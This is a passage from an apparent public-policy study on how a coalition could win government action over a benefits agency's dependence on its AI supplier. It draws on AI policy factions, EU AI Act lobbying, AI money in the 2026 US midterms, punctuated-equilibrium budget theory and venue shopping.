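The United States is a good place to practise this mapping because its AI politics are the most visible. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, divides the people who shape US AI policy into six factions. Nobody has presented all six with a finding like the one about casework, so the matches below are inferences from their stated beliefs.

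Members of the AI Safety faction think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules for the companies that build the strongest models. They would recognise the loss of human control at the benefits agency, but many would reject the case as too small because the agency's system is ordinary software that threatens nobody's life.

The AI Populists start by asking who has power. An earlier edition of Gage's *AI Factions* describes how they use concerns about job losses and surveillance to recruit people to larger demands about concentrated wealth and control. An agency that cannot function without its supplier is a good example for them, but they would probably delete the claim that nobody is to blame.

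For the AI Ethics faction, "safety" means freedom from bias and discrimination. The problem of claimants who cannot get a refusal reconsidered fits that concern well. The faction's members would resist conceding that the system makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers, at least until someone had compared error rates for different groups of claimants.

On the right, the MAGA Populists distrust large technology companies. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes their fear that AI will displace workers and put power in the hands of "a tiny and unaccountable elite", and finds their labour proposals vague. These populists could accept that a supplier should not decide citizens' entitlements, but would find it much harder to accept hiring more civil servants.

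The Tech Right, led by investors and technology executives, expects abundance from AI and thinks regulation protects established firms and helps China. It would dismiss most of the finding. But its complaint about protecting established firms also applies to a supplier the agency can't replace, so some members might support open data formats and regular competition for the contract. Gage describes the sixth faction, the Pragmatists, as people who shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. They could make the proposed staff test workable, but would probably not be interested in the theory behind it.

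Researchers usually find one to five coalitions in a field, fewer than Gage's six factions. In a conference paper, Müller-Perron and a co-author (2025) apply the framework to American AI policy under President Biden and find two coalitions. One wanted minimal regulation and prevailed over the other, which wanted stricter controls. The two counts are compatible because Gage groups people mainly by outlook, and groups with different outlooks can still work for the same policy. In the June 2026 primary in New York, for example, AI Safety and AI Populist committees both spent money on the same candidate.

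Gage's labels need checking against the groups' own statements. Gage lists the Alliance for a Better Future with the Tech Right as a "pro-AI group". Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* reports that the Alliance started as a coalition of family-policy and conservative organisations that wanted guardrails and accused technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty". Either Gage's guide is wrong or the group changed sides, and only the group's later statements could show which.

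Labour is also split across factions. Gage notes that building unions want jobs constructing data centres, while two unions of teachers and professors help fund an AI Populist committee. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has not united its members around one position on AI.

### Lobbying over the European Union's AI Act

European evidence allows a more exact comparison of interests because all respondents answered the same questions. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation, which preceded the EU's AI Act. Businesses and their associations sent about 40% of them. Respondents rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination and unexplainable decisions, and six possible legal requirements on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important").

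| Type of respondent | Predicted average concern about AI |
|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 |
| Academic | 4.39 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 |

Businesses were clearly less worried than other groups, but even their score was close to "important". Support for mandatory requirements averaged 4.5 across all respondents. Businesses preferred laxer rules than other groups did, and the differences were larger in countries with stronger AI industries. More opposition is therefore likely where the supplier belongs to a large domestic AI sector.

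Of the six requirements in the questionnaire, human oversight was the closest to the casework finding. High scores for it do not show that a coalition exists, because a company can agree with a principle on a form without committing to anything. In June 2023, when the law was close to adoption, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for laxer rules. It would be better to tell the agency's suppliers who pays for the annual test and ask whether they would support it.

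Some of those who submitted written comments are more promising allies. Tallberg and colleagues quote a Brussels organisation that works with undocumented migrants and objected to AI in public services "without adequate democratic oversight". The organisation probably never saw itself as part of AI politics, but it had already stated half of the casework finding.

### What AI money achieved in the 2026 midterms

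Money is the easiest of the six resources to count in the United States, and the congressional elections of November 2026 tested its value. Most of the AI money came through super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network wants light regulation under a single national law. Its main funders are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The Public First network wants stronger safeguards and has large backing from the AI company Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

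The totals depend on the tracker used. Gage uses the Transformer AI Campaign Finance Tracker's total of $72.3 million as of 6 November, made up of $27.9 million from the Tech Right and $44.4 million from AI Safety and AI Populist committees. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports $79 million across 68 seats, using Molly White's Tech Influence Watch. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept of Federal Election Commission records up to late October, found that the two big networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

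The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law, was running. Gage's September edition, which also uses Transformer's data, reports that four committees spent $21.3 million supporting Bores and a Leading the Future affiliate spent $8.2 million opposing him. Sledge gives the same $21.3 million figure for the two networks' combined spending for and against him. Gage's version seems more reliable, because the amounts listed for the four committees add up to that figure.

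Bores lost with 35% of the vote to 39%, although the committees supporting him outspent the one opposing him by 2.6 to 1. The result is weak evidence of voters' views on regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and had about $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, who gave no AI-related reason for it.

In the general election, Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive races and lost all three, including a Senate race in South Carolina. It won in safe seats and also backed a successful Democrat in Florida. Public First's Democrats won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California. Of its five best-known Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Two AI Populist committees opposed a total of ten candidates, including one whom both opposed. All ten lost, and nine of them were Republicans.

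Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day. Party alone predicts nearly all of these results, regardless of the candidate's position on AI or who was paying. The two exceptions are Ricketts and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom one of the Populist committees opposed. Public First supported stronger safeguards through both of its arms, and its candidates' results still split by party, as they would have if the money had no effect. Local votes against data centres the same day suggest that AI mattered to some voters, but not that the committees' advertising changed anyone's mind.

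The committees' own success rates are no better evidence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, reached a success rate of about 92%. It backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A fair test would compare candidates who received AI money with similar candidates in similar districts who did not, since the Democratic wave would have helped or hurt both. Even that comparison would be limited, because the committees chose where to spend and few races were competitive.

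Both networks deserve a high score for money on the researcher's map, with a note that nobody knows how much influence it buys. Neither has shown interest in how a benefits office uses software. A group that wants a staff test there would probably gain more from one sympathetic committee chair than from a super PAC.

### Can anyone map so new a field?

Some critics will say that AI politics is too young for its coalitions to be mapped. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected coalitions to stay stable for a decade only in major disputes over policy core beliefs. The studies that Weible and Nohrstedt summarise found defections as well as stability, even in older fields. The 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* counted three camps in AI, and Gage now counts six. If the number of camps doubles in three years, a map of them may be out of date before a bill reaches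 its second reading.

That is a good reason not to predict who will be allied with whom in 2036, but a weaker reason not to list the coalitions for next year. Two writers can also count coalitions differently even when nobody has changed sides. Some alignments have become clearer. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws clarified those within both parties. Coalitions in a new field can take a long time to settle. Sabatier and Anne Brasher studied environmental policy at Lake Tahoe from 1964 to 1985 and described a "vague consensus" that gave way to clearly separate coalitions.

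An unsettled field even helps someone with new evidence. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, expect AI policy to grow more rigid as interests and ways of describing the problem become fixed. Until then, a group still forming its views can build a finding into its policy core beliefs, where the finding would last.

The objection is weakest in the casework example, because most of the participants are long established. Unions, charities and finance ministries have disagreed about public services for generations. AI is a new subject for them, but their policy core beliefs about staffing and entitlement predate it.

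### A coalition for the casework finding

The table applies the method to the hypothetical agency. Its entries are starting guesses for the researcher to correct from documents and interviews.

| Possible participants | Part of the finding they would accept | Part they would reject | Main resources | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants' charities | Nobody competent can reconsider a refusal | The system makes fewer mistakes than people did | Case histories, public sympathy | Core of the coalition |
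| Public-sector unions | The agency ran down its trained staff | A small expert team would be enough | Members in other agencies, organisers, money | Strong ally that might settle early |
| Academics in law, computing and public administration | Nobody can check how the system applies the law | Firm claims drawn from a single agency | Information | Designers of the staff test |
| State auditors and members of spending committees | The government pays for a service it can't verify | A large and permanent rise in staff | Authority to demand records | Brokers |
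| Rival software suppliers | The agency cannot change supplier | Claimants need human decisions | Technical knowledge, money | Occasional ally on contract terms |
| Finance ministry, agency managers and present supplier | Payments need a backup | Automation went too far | Legal authority, budget, data | Dominant coalition |

The ministry, the managers and the supplier built the present system, and a coalition in power seldom abandons the core of its own programme. The researcher would do better to ask for something they can treat as a detail, such as the annual staff test, which leaves automation in place. The test also produces figures, and Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected opponents to learn most readily from accepted quantitative data, discussed in a respected forum with professional standards. The auditors might accept the figures even if the managers dismissed them.

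The supporters don't need a common reason. Stix and Maas borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people back the same measure without settling their deeper disagreements. Charities could support the test for the sake of claimants, and unions for the sake of skilled public work. They would still have to trust one another. Wesche et al. (2025) identify trust, along with shared beliefs and resources, as helping coalitions coordinate.

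The unions are the most likely to leave the coalition. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected leaders of groups that defend material interests to have more room for compromise than leaders of groups devoted to a cause, so a union might accept redundancy pay and drop the test. The researcher should therefore get the charities and at least one auditor to commit to the test before the agency and the union begin to negotiate.

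## Judging when governments will pay attention

A coalition that agrees on the annual staff test may still wait years for a minister to look at it. The benefits agency grows only slightly more dependent on its system each year, so ministers have no reason in any particular year to drop other business. Punctuated equilibrium theory, which Baumgartner and Jones set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), describes both this kind of neglect and the sudden changes that sometimes end it.

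### Why attention comes in bursts

Politicians have far more information than they have the attention to use. Interest groups, think tanks and agencies all produce reports, partly because a group that stays silent leaves its competitors to supply the facts. The Centre on Constitutional Change's *Why Isn't Government Policy More Preventive?* applies the problem of limited attention to Britain, where policymakers can attend to only a tiny share of their responsibilities, although the UK and Scottish governments both like to say that prevention is better than cure.

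American nuclear power went through both the quiet years and the dramatic change that Baumgartner and Jones describe in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) recall in *A Failure to Communicate* that specialists decided nuclear policy among themselves as long as people associated nuclear power with growth and prosperity. Once people associated it with health risks and environmental disaster, more congressional committees, the courts and the press got involved, and the industry faced severe limits. Political scientists call this positive feedback because each new participant gives others a reason to join.

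*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) explains how individual decisions produce this pattern. A fully rational minister would combine many indicators, weight each by relevance and reliability, and change policy in proportion to the total. For the benefits agency, the indicators might include the error rate, the price of the supplier's contract and the number of staff who can decide a claim. Real decision-makers tend to fix on one indicator, a habit Jones and Baumgartner call "indicator lock". If managers watch only the error rate, the service seems to improve every year while the number of staff who can decide a claim falls. The result is disproportionate information processing, in which the gap between the current policy and the one that all the indicators would justify grows until somebody has to deal with it all at once.

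An event may make governments pay attention to a problem they had neglected even if it reveals little new information. Policymakers had plenty of evidence of problems at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until newspapers published photographs of the abuse.

Jones and Baumgartner trace institutional friction to four difficulties in responding to a problem: getting the parties to agree, carrying out the agreement, finding the relevant facts, and noticing that there is a decision to make. At the benefits agency, noticing is probably the greatest difficulty at first.

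They express the idea in two equations. Without friction, R = bS, where R is the change in policy, b is the benefit of acting on the signal and S is the signal's strength. With a fixed amount of friction C, R = bS − C, so the government ignores weak signals but still responds in proportion to strong ones. Jones and Baumgartner consider fixed friction unrealistic. Opponents can use the rules to block a change, but when the signal is strong enough, people who might have resisted join the winning side and push for more change than the signal justifies. Friction therefore falls just as the demand for action rises, and policy can jump from doing too little to doing too much.

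### What government budgets show

Jones and Baumgartner looked for this pattern in American federal spending. They calculated the annual percentage change in each budget category from 1947 to 2003, after inflation, and plotted how often changes of each size occurred. If governments only made small random adjustments to last year's budget, the plot would form a bell curve. The actual plot had a taller, narrower peak, fewer medium-sized changes and more very large ones.

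A fat-tailed distribution has more extreme values than a bell curve. For comparison, Jones and Baumgartner drew a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. On that curve, a change more than 90 points from the average would occur about once in 370 cases. In a fat-tailed distribution with the same spread, such changes are more common, but so are years with almost no change. The typical programme grew by about 4% a year, but that figure is a poor guide to the years when it changed most.

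Jones and Baumgartner argue that the large changes need not come from wars or financial crashes, because excessive reliance on one indicator can produce fat tails by itself. Under the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences tends towards a bell curve even if none of them follows one. They simulated five indicators with 10,000 random values each and distorted all five so that none had a normal distribution. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when the tails are fat, was 2.94 when they added the indicators with equal weights. It was 5.65 when one indicator had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each.

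Jones and Baumgartner go too far, however, in concluding that fat tails must come from the way governments process information, because the budget evidence also fits some other explanations. A war can move many indicators at once, so the influences on budgets are not independent. They also pooled many budget categories because each had too few years of data. Combining steady programmes with volatile ones produces fat tails even if each programme follows its own bell curve.

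In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found the pattern in a range of Western democracies, not just the United States. They proposed that the changes follow a power law, a formula in which larger changes become rarer at a fixed rate. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) later urged caution about the formula because the usual graphical check for power laws is unreliable, according to the summary of their paper in *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*. Budgets can still have fat tails without following that exact formula.

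Denmark is the most useful comparison for the benefits agency, which answers to a parliament. In *Stability and Punctuations in Public Spending*, Breunig, Koski and Mortensen (2010) found that Danish and American spending had a similar mix of small, medium and large changes despite very different institutions, so a parliamentary majority evidently doesn't stop a government from having a short attention span.

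Friction also varies within a government. Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found more friction at later stages of policymaking. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner) attributes most of the pattern in policy outputs to friction. Asking a parliamentary question takes little effort, while changing a budget requires many people to agree. The researcher may therefore see several hearings and some sympathetic speeches on the casework finding years before anyone pays for a trained caseworker.

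The agency's staff cuts would barely show in such data, because each year's cut was small and would fall near the middle of the distribution, among the changes that attract no attention.

### A friction model of the benefits agency

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how the timing works. Suppose an index from 0 to 100 measures how much the agency depends on its AI system, and ministers would accept a score of 40 if they thought about it. The gap, which is the agency's score minus 40, starts at zero and grows by 3 points a year.

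A government without friction would correct those 3 points every year. This government acts only when the gap reaches 12 points, because the trouble of reopening contracts and budgets outweighs the benefit of closing a smaller gap. It does nothing for three years and acts in year four, when the press and the opposition want something dramatic. If ministers overshoot by 30%, they reduce dependence by 12 × 1.3 = 15.6 points, which takes the agency 3.6 points below the level they would have accepted. They might ban the system from simple claims that it handled well, and claimants would wait longer for their money.

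Now suppose the threshold rises by 4 points a year, because reversal gets harder as experienced staff leave. After four years the gap is again 12 points, but the threshold has reached 28. After ten years the gap is 30 and the threshold is 52. Because the threshold rises faster than the gap, the government gets further from acting as the problem gets worse, and it never acts.

In general, if the gap grows by g points a year and the threshold starts at T and rises by h points a year, the gap reaches the threshold after T/(g − h) years when g is larger than h, and never otherwise. The gap must also reach the threshold before it hits its maximum of 60, which is set by the index stopping at 100. The table uses g = 3 and T = 12.

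| Annual rise in the threshold (h) | Year of action | Gap in that year | Correction with a 30% overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 15.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 23.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 46.8 |
| 2.5 | Never: the gap stops at 60 in year 20, when the threshold is 62 | – | – |
| 4 | Never | – | – |

Whether a government overreacts late or never reacts therefore depends on whether the problem grows faster than the threshold for correcting it, and for long enough. The faster the threshold rises, the later and larger the correction is, until the threshold rises so fast that no correction comes. For the first ten years, an outsider could not distinguish a government heading for a 46.8-point correction from one that will never act, because neither does anything in that time.

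When ministers act also depends on how much of the gap they see. If they notice only half of it, the part they see grows by 1.5 points a year. With a fixed threshold of 12, they would take eight years to act, and the real gap would then be 24. If the threshold rose by 2 points a year, they would never act, whereas ministers who saw the whole gap would act in year 12. The annual staff test could show ministers the rest of the gap and so lead them to act, even if it did nothing to reduce dependence directly. Caseworkers once supplied the same information informally when they told their managers what the system got wrong.

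A scandal can also close the distance by making the gap look larger or action look easier. If the threshold rises by 4 points a year, the scandal has to make up 13 points in year one and 22 in year ten. A modest failure early on may therefore do more to prompt government action than a worse one later.

Real costs do not rise in a straight line. A rival supplier with compatible software, for example, could suddenly lower the threshold. The model is most useful for deciding what to measure: how fast dependence is growing, how much of it ministers can see, and how quickly the cost of reversing it is rising.

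### Crime, climate change and bird flu

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, study slow threats of this sort, which they call creeping crises. A creeping crisis threatens widely shared values or the systems people need to live. It develops slowly and smaller incidents give warning of it, but it receives uneven attention and an inadequate response. Their examples include AIDS in the 1980s, which the Reagan administration began to treat as a full health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.

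Their account suggests why the threshold might be high from the start. Governments have specialists for agreed risks and for emergencies, but a creeping crisis is neither, so nobody is clearly responsible for it. Treating a symptom can also end public interest. If the benefits agency compensated a hundred wrongly refused claimants, newspapers might stop covering the story while the agency remained just as dependent. Boin and colleagues add that a society may recognise a threat and still live with it because people value the things that produce it, such as cheap antibiotics or free movement.

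The article proposes a definition and research questions but does not test them. Most of its examples are threats that eventually became famous. Nobody knows how many slow problems faded on their own or did their damage without becoming a public crisis.

Crime in the United States is a slow problem that the government responded to. Wolfe and colleagues describe how violent crime rose quickly from the late 1960s, and how press coverage, public concern and congressional attention rose with it. Federal spending on crime increased, levelled off for some years, and then began a long, steep rise in the mid-1980s. Attention led to more policymaking, which drew more attention, and this continued even after the crime rate stopped rising.

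This looks like the overshoot in the friction model, except that in the model the government stops after a single correction. In the crime case, the first response created more coverage and more demand for action. A continued response isn't necessarily excessive, since a crime rate can stop rising and still be high. The case shows that a response can stop tracking the trend that started it, but it doesn't show how much spending would have been right.

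Climate change is the contrasting case. DeLeo's *Anticipatory Policymaking* (2015) examines how American government institutions deal with problems that lie mostly in the future, using nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming as cases. In an interview with Murphy in *Getting Ready for Disaster*, DeLeo explains that governments hesitate to spend scarce money on something that may not happen, and that without a tangible threat they set the issue aside, as they did with climate change. Governments have since responded, but long after the measurements gave them reason to act.

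Both problems had indicators, so measurement alone cannot explain the difference. People could connect a rising crime rate with victims they read about, and the government already had police forces and prisons to spend money on. Reducing emissions meant changing how people travelled and heated their homes. In the model's terms, the cost of acting on climate change was much higher. But it's easy to choose a threshold once you know the outcome, and two cases picked for their outcomes cannot confirm the model. A fair test would estimate the threshold in advance, for instance by getting a yearly quote for retraining enough caseworkers to run the agency by hand.

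The response to bird flu suggests that a government can act before a disaster. DeLeo told Murphy that three things draw policymakers' attention: sudden events that make a problem hard to ignore ("focusing events"), feedback from existing policies, and indicators. Only indicators offer much hope of early action. Counts of bird flu cases and deaths let officials track the disease and plan for a pandemic before one began. But advocates still had to persuade people that the figures pointed to a coming crisis.

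Such planning is hard to defend afterwards. DeLeo points out that nobody could test how well the bird flu plans worked, because the outbreak did not come. Similarly, if the benefits agency paid thirty trained caseworkers for ten years and the supplier never withdrew, a finance minister could call the spending a waste. The annual test would help, because each year the caseworkers would do useful work checking how the system applies the law.

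The casework finding currently resembles climate change more than crime or bird flu. The agency depends on what causes the problem, and it does not regularly measure what it has lost. But the remedy is far cheaper than changing a country's energy supply and does not require the public to change its habits.

### When ministers prefer to react late

The friction model treats delay as a kind of inertia, but Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that politicians sometimes choose to do too little or too much. They underreact to avoid blame, and may later overreact to please voters or show how strongly they feel. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, one reason to underreact is that a minister who recognises a creeping crisis also admits that the government neglected it, which Boin and colleagues sum up as "if you own it, you broke it". A minister who expects to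 leave office before year ten has even less reason to speak up in year five.

If delay is a choice, more evidence may not end it. The minister may understand the casework finding and still see no advantage in announcing it. Reducing the blame attached to acting would help more. A new minister can say the problem was inherited, so a change of government may lower the threshold even though nothing has changed at the agency.

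Overreaction is difficult to identify. Maor defines it in *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019) as a policy whose real or perceived social costs are not offset by its benefits. Applying this definition requires a standard for what a proportionate policy would have been, and Maor's *Disproportionate policy response* acknowledges that this standard is a problem for research. In the friction model, 15.6 points is too much only because the example stipulates that ministers would accept a score of 40, a figure actual ministers would argue about.

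In a post for the London School of Economics, Maor argues that governments may design a disproportionate response and sometimes achieve their aims with it. The post introduces the idea with central banks' policies in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The benefits agency might similarly have good reason to make a large correction. If training a caseworker takes three years, a correction that closes only today's gap will be about 9 points short when the recruits are ready.

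### The votes against data centres in 2026

Public attention to AI rose sharply in the American elections of November 2026, most visibly over data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won. Chow writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

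The number of ballot measures doesn't show what the whole country thinks, because measures tend to reach the ballot where a proposed building has already annoyed people. An exit poll reportedly found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their vote, but that figure deserves little weight without the wording of the question and details of the sample. The poll also combines two subjects, so a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about losing a job to AI could give the same answer. The Democratic gains that year and the campaign spending make it even harder to isolate AI's effect on the results.

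Even if public anger was as widespread as these figures suggest, little of it may extend to the benefits agency. A data centre has an address, an owner and a construction start date. People living nearby can see what they object to, and a local vote can stop it. Nobody can vote on the agency's gradual loss of caseworkers, and the people it will harm are spread out. Opponents of a data centre also have a deadline, because a building is easiest to stop before construction begins. The agency passed several comparable moments in years three and five without anyone noticing.

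Attention to data centres could even distract legislators from the finding. If legislators treated data centres as the main sign of trouble with AI, that would be another case of indicator lock. They could pass a strict planning law and tell voters they had dealt with AI, while leaving every public agency as dependent as before.

Nuclear power lost support across several institutions once its image changed, and AI's image may be changing in a similar way. Wolfe and colleagues argue that the press can draw policymakers' attention to an issue, though it rarely changes their opinions. A legislator who has just won a seat by opposing a data centre may be more willing than before to consider other evidence about AI.

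The precedents suggest that attention to one issue spreads most easily to closely related issues. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, advocates used the coverage to obtain new laws on oil pollution and clean-up, according to Wolfe and colleagues. Those laws were closely related to the spill. A data centre and a benefits office have much less in common, though public spending might connect them. People who object to subsidising a company's data centre may also object to a public service being unable to switch suppliers.

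A researcher could check whether attention carries over by comparing councils in places that rejected data centres with similar councils that held no vote. If it does, the first group should begin asking how their own offices use AI, and ask more often than the second. Until someone finds such a difference, the votes are a good reason to ask for a meeting, but not to expect support. They are even weaker evidence about a benefits agency in another country.

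### Signs to watch and what to have ready

The theory doesn't predict when a burst of attention will come, so the coalition needs to recognise one early. The table lists signs it could watch for in the benefits agency case. They follow from the theories above, but nobody has tested how well they predict a burst as a set.

| Sign | Why it may matter | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers write less about savings and more about refused claimants | The policy image is changing | Give reporters figures on who can still decide a claim |
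| A second committee or an auditor asks for the agency's records | The issue is leaving its usual circle of specialists | Offer to design a trial of the staff test |
| Payments stop for a day, or the agency cannot confirm that it has applied a new law | A small incident reveals the dependence | Publish the connection before the agency repairs the symptom |
| A new minister takes office | Admitting past neglect costs less | Ask for a decision in the first few weeks |
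| The supplier's contract nears renewal | Changing the terms is cheaper than usual | Supply contract wording on data and backup staff |
| The agency offers compensation or a new complaints line | Attention may soon end | Ask who will decide the reopened claims |

Press coverage alone is a weak sign that a government will pay attention. Wolfe and colleagues report that media attention affected how quickly American bills became law but had no direct effect on whether they passed. An auditor's request for records is probably a stronger sign than a week of headlines, because the auditor has to do something with the answer.

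Most importantly, the coalition should establish a baseline now by finding out how many employees can decide a claim without the system, how long they take, and what it would cost to train more. Collecting these figures every year would show how fast things are getting worse, which a single figure collected after a scandal can't. If the agency refuses to cooperate, retired caseworkers could decide a set of anonymised or invented claims and compare their answers.

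Journals for auditors and public administrators would be a sensible place to publish the first results. Wolfe and colleagues cite the history of child abuse as a public issue in the United States, where campaigners used medical journals as well as the general press to turn a private matter into a government concern. Articles in such journals give a minister's advisers a respectable source when they suddenly need to read about the subject.

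The coalition also needs to draft a small and a large version of its remedy. In a quiet year, it could ask for a trial in one office, with a few retired caseworkers deciding a hundred claims. During a burst of attention, it could ask for a legal duty to keep enough staff to run essential payments by hand for a month. Each draft should include a cost and a recruitment timetable, since ministers under pressure will choose from the proposals that are ready.

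The larger draft needs to guard against overreaction. A minister who wants to look decisive may prefer to switch the system off, and an agency without caseworkers would then pay nobody. The draft should therefore list the claims the system will keep handling while staff are trained. It should also require a review after two years, when the first test results are in and press coverage has moved on.

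## Choosing among legislatures, regulators, courts and local bodies

Both drafts of the staff test need an institution with the power to adopt them. Parliament could write the test into law, the procurement office could put it in the supplier's contract, an auditor could recommend it, and a court might address the same subject when ruling on a single refused claim. These venues differ in who may approach them, what they accept as proof and what they can order, so a finding that leads to action in one may not in another.

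*Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011), a textbook chapter on Baumgartner and Jones's theory, describes two options for people who are losing in one venue. They can try to change minds there by drawing attention to a neglected side of the issue, or look for a more sympathetic audience elsewhere, usually by trial and error. The second option is possible because few problems belong naturally to one institution or level of government.

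### How American nuclear power lost its protected venues

Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* that Americans in 1955 expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Supporters also promised jobs, cleaner air and independence from imported oil. The industry's experts, the Atomic Energy Commission and a few congressional committees controlled nuclear policy at the time, an arrangement political scientists call a policy monopoly. Members of a policy monopoly keep outsiders away partly by making the subject seem technical and dull.

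In the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists began raising safety concerns at the public hearings on each plant's licence, which were part of the monopoly's own procedures. During the 1970s, critical press articles came to outnumber favourable ones. Courts applied a 1969 environmental law to licensing decisions the commission had already made. State and local governments used planning law to delay construction. According to Cairney, each venue that accepted the safety argument made that argument more respectable in the others.

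The American nuclear industry was in trouble before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Cairney dates the last commissioning of a new plant (as of 2011) to 1977. Venue shopping was probably not the only cause of the decline. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand would have discouraged utilities anyway, although the stricter regulation caused some of the rise in costs.

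The benefits agency is still in the quiet period, and it has nothing like a licence hearing, where critics could speak on a known date before the system took over another kind of decision.

### Canadian forest campaigners go abroad

According to Stefanick's *Baby Stumpy and the War in the Woods* (2001), environmental groups in British Columbia had long had no part in decisions about logging. In 1993 some of them looked for help abroad. Ancient Forest Alliance's *Clayoquot protest 20 years ago transformed face of environmentalism* describes how two campaigners, Garth Lenz and Valerie Langer, flew to Europe and urged organisations there to press buyers of Canadian paper to cancel their contracts. That summer police arrested more than 800 people for blocking a logging road at Clayoquot Sound, and campaigners later toured Canada and Europe with the stump of a 390-year-old cedar.

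Boycotts followed, and then came the most significant changes in the province's forest policy in decades, according to the description of Pralle's *Branching Out, Digging In*. The book compares this dispute with one in California that involved four times as much land. There the two sides negotiated a compromise, but it broke down and the dispute ended up in court. The two disputes differed in too many ways for the comparison to prove that going abroad caused the different outcomes.

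A German paper buyer had no authority over a Canadian forest, so it was not strictly a venue. The province made the decision, but foreign customers made it harder for the province to ignore the campaigners. Swarthmore College's *Greenpeace and others pressure international buyers, protect Great Bear Rainforest, Canada, 1994-2001* describes a later campaign that also pressured overseas buyers, this time to protect eighty undeveloped watersheds.

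Benefit claimants cannot switch to another provider. The closest equivalent to switching would be for other governments that buy from the same supplier to start asking how their agencies would manage without that supplier.

Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, uses the Canadian case to show that groups choose venues partly by experimenting, not just by calculating where they will win. They also choose venues that suit their organisation and identity, and they move when their understanding of the problem changes. A charity known for its lawsuits may therefore take the casework finding to court even if an auditor could do more with it.

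### Six tests for a venue

*The Adaptive Venue Shopping Framework* (Ley and Weber, 2015) draws on interviews with 35 people about a long dispute over smoke from burning grass-seed fields in Idaho and Washington State. When choosing venues, new campaign groups considered their own political, legal and technical resources, their opponents' resources, and how accessible each venue was. Access depended on how firmly opponents controlled the venue and how open its members were to the group's description of the problem.

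Those factors concern the contest between two sides, but a coalition also needs to know what the institution itself can do. Each of the following tests is harder to pass when harms develop slowly and are shared by many people.

| Test | What to ask | Difficulty with a slow, shared harm |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over the cause | Can it change the decisions that create the dependence? | Many bodies can correct one wrong refusal but not the loss of staff |
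| Who may bring a matter | Must somebody prove a personal injury, or can anyone write in? | Future claimants don't know who they are |
| Evidence | Does it consider trends and tests, or only individual cases? | No single decision at the agency was unreasonable |
| Speed | Will it decide while experienced caseworkers can still return? | Each year of delay makes the remedy more expensive |
| Remedy | Can it make the agency keep trained staff? | Compensation does not restore expertise |
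| Risk of reversal | Who can undo the decision, and how easily? | If the remedy works, nothing happens that would remind people why it exists |

*Shopping in the political arena*, which uses a survey of charter school advocates in three American states, finds that limited resources restrict how many venues a group targets. Agreement with lawmakers' ideology affected the choice, but most advocates were also drawn to any venue already working on their issue. Choosing such a venue saves a group the effort of getting the issue noticed, but it can also lead the group to a committee that is active on the issue and has no authority over the cause of the problem.

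### Who may regulate AI in the United States?

American legislators have spent much of the past two years arguing about whether Congress or the states should regulate AI. The technology industry wants preemption, a national law or order that overrides state law. In 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

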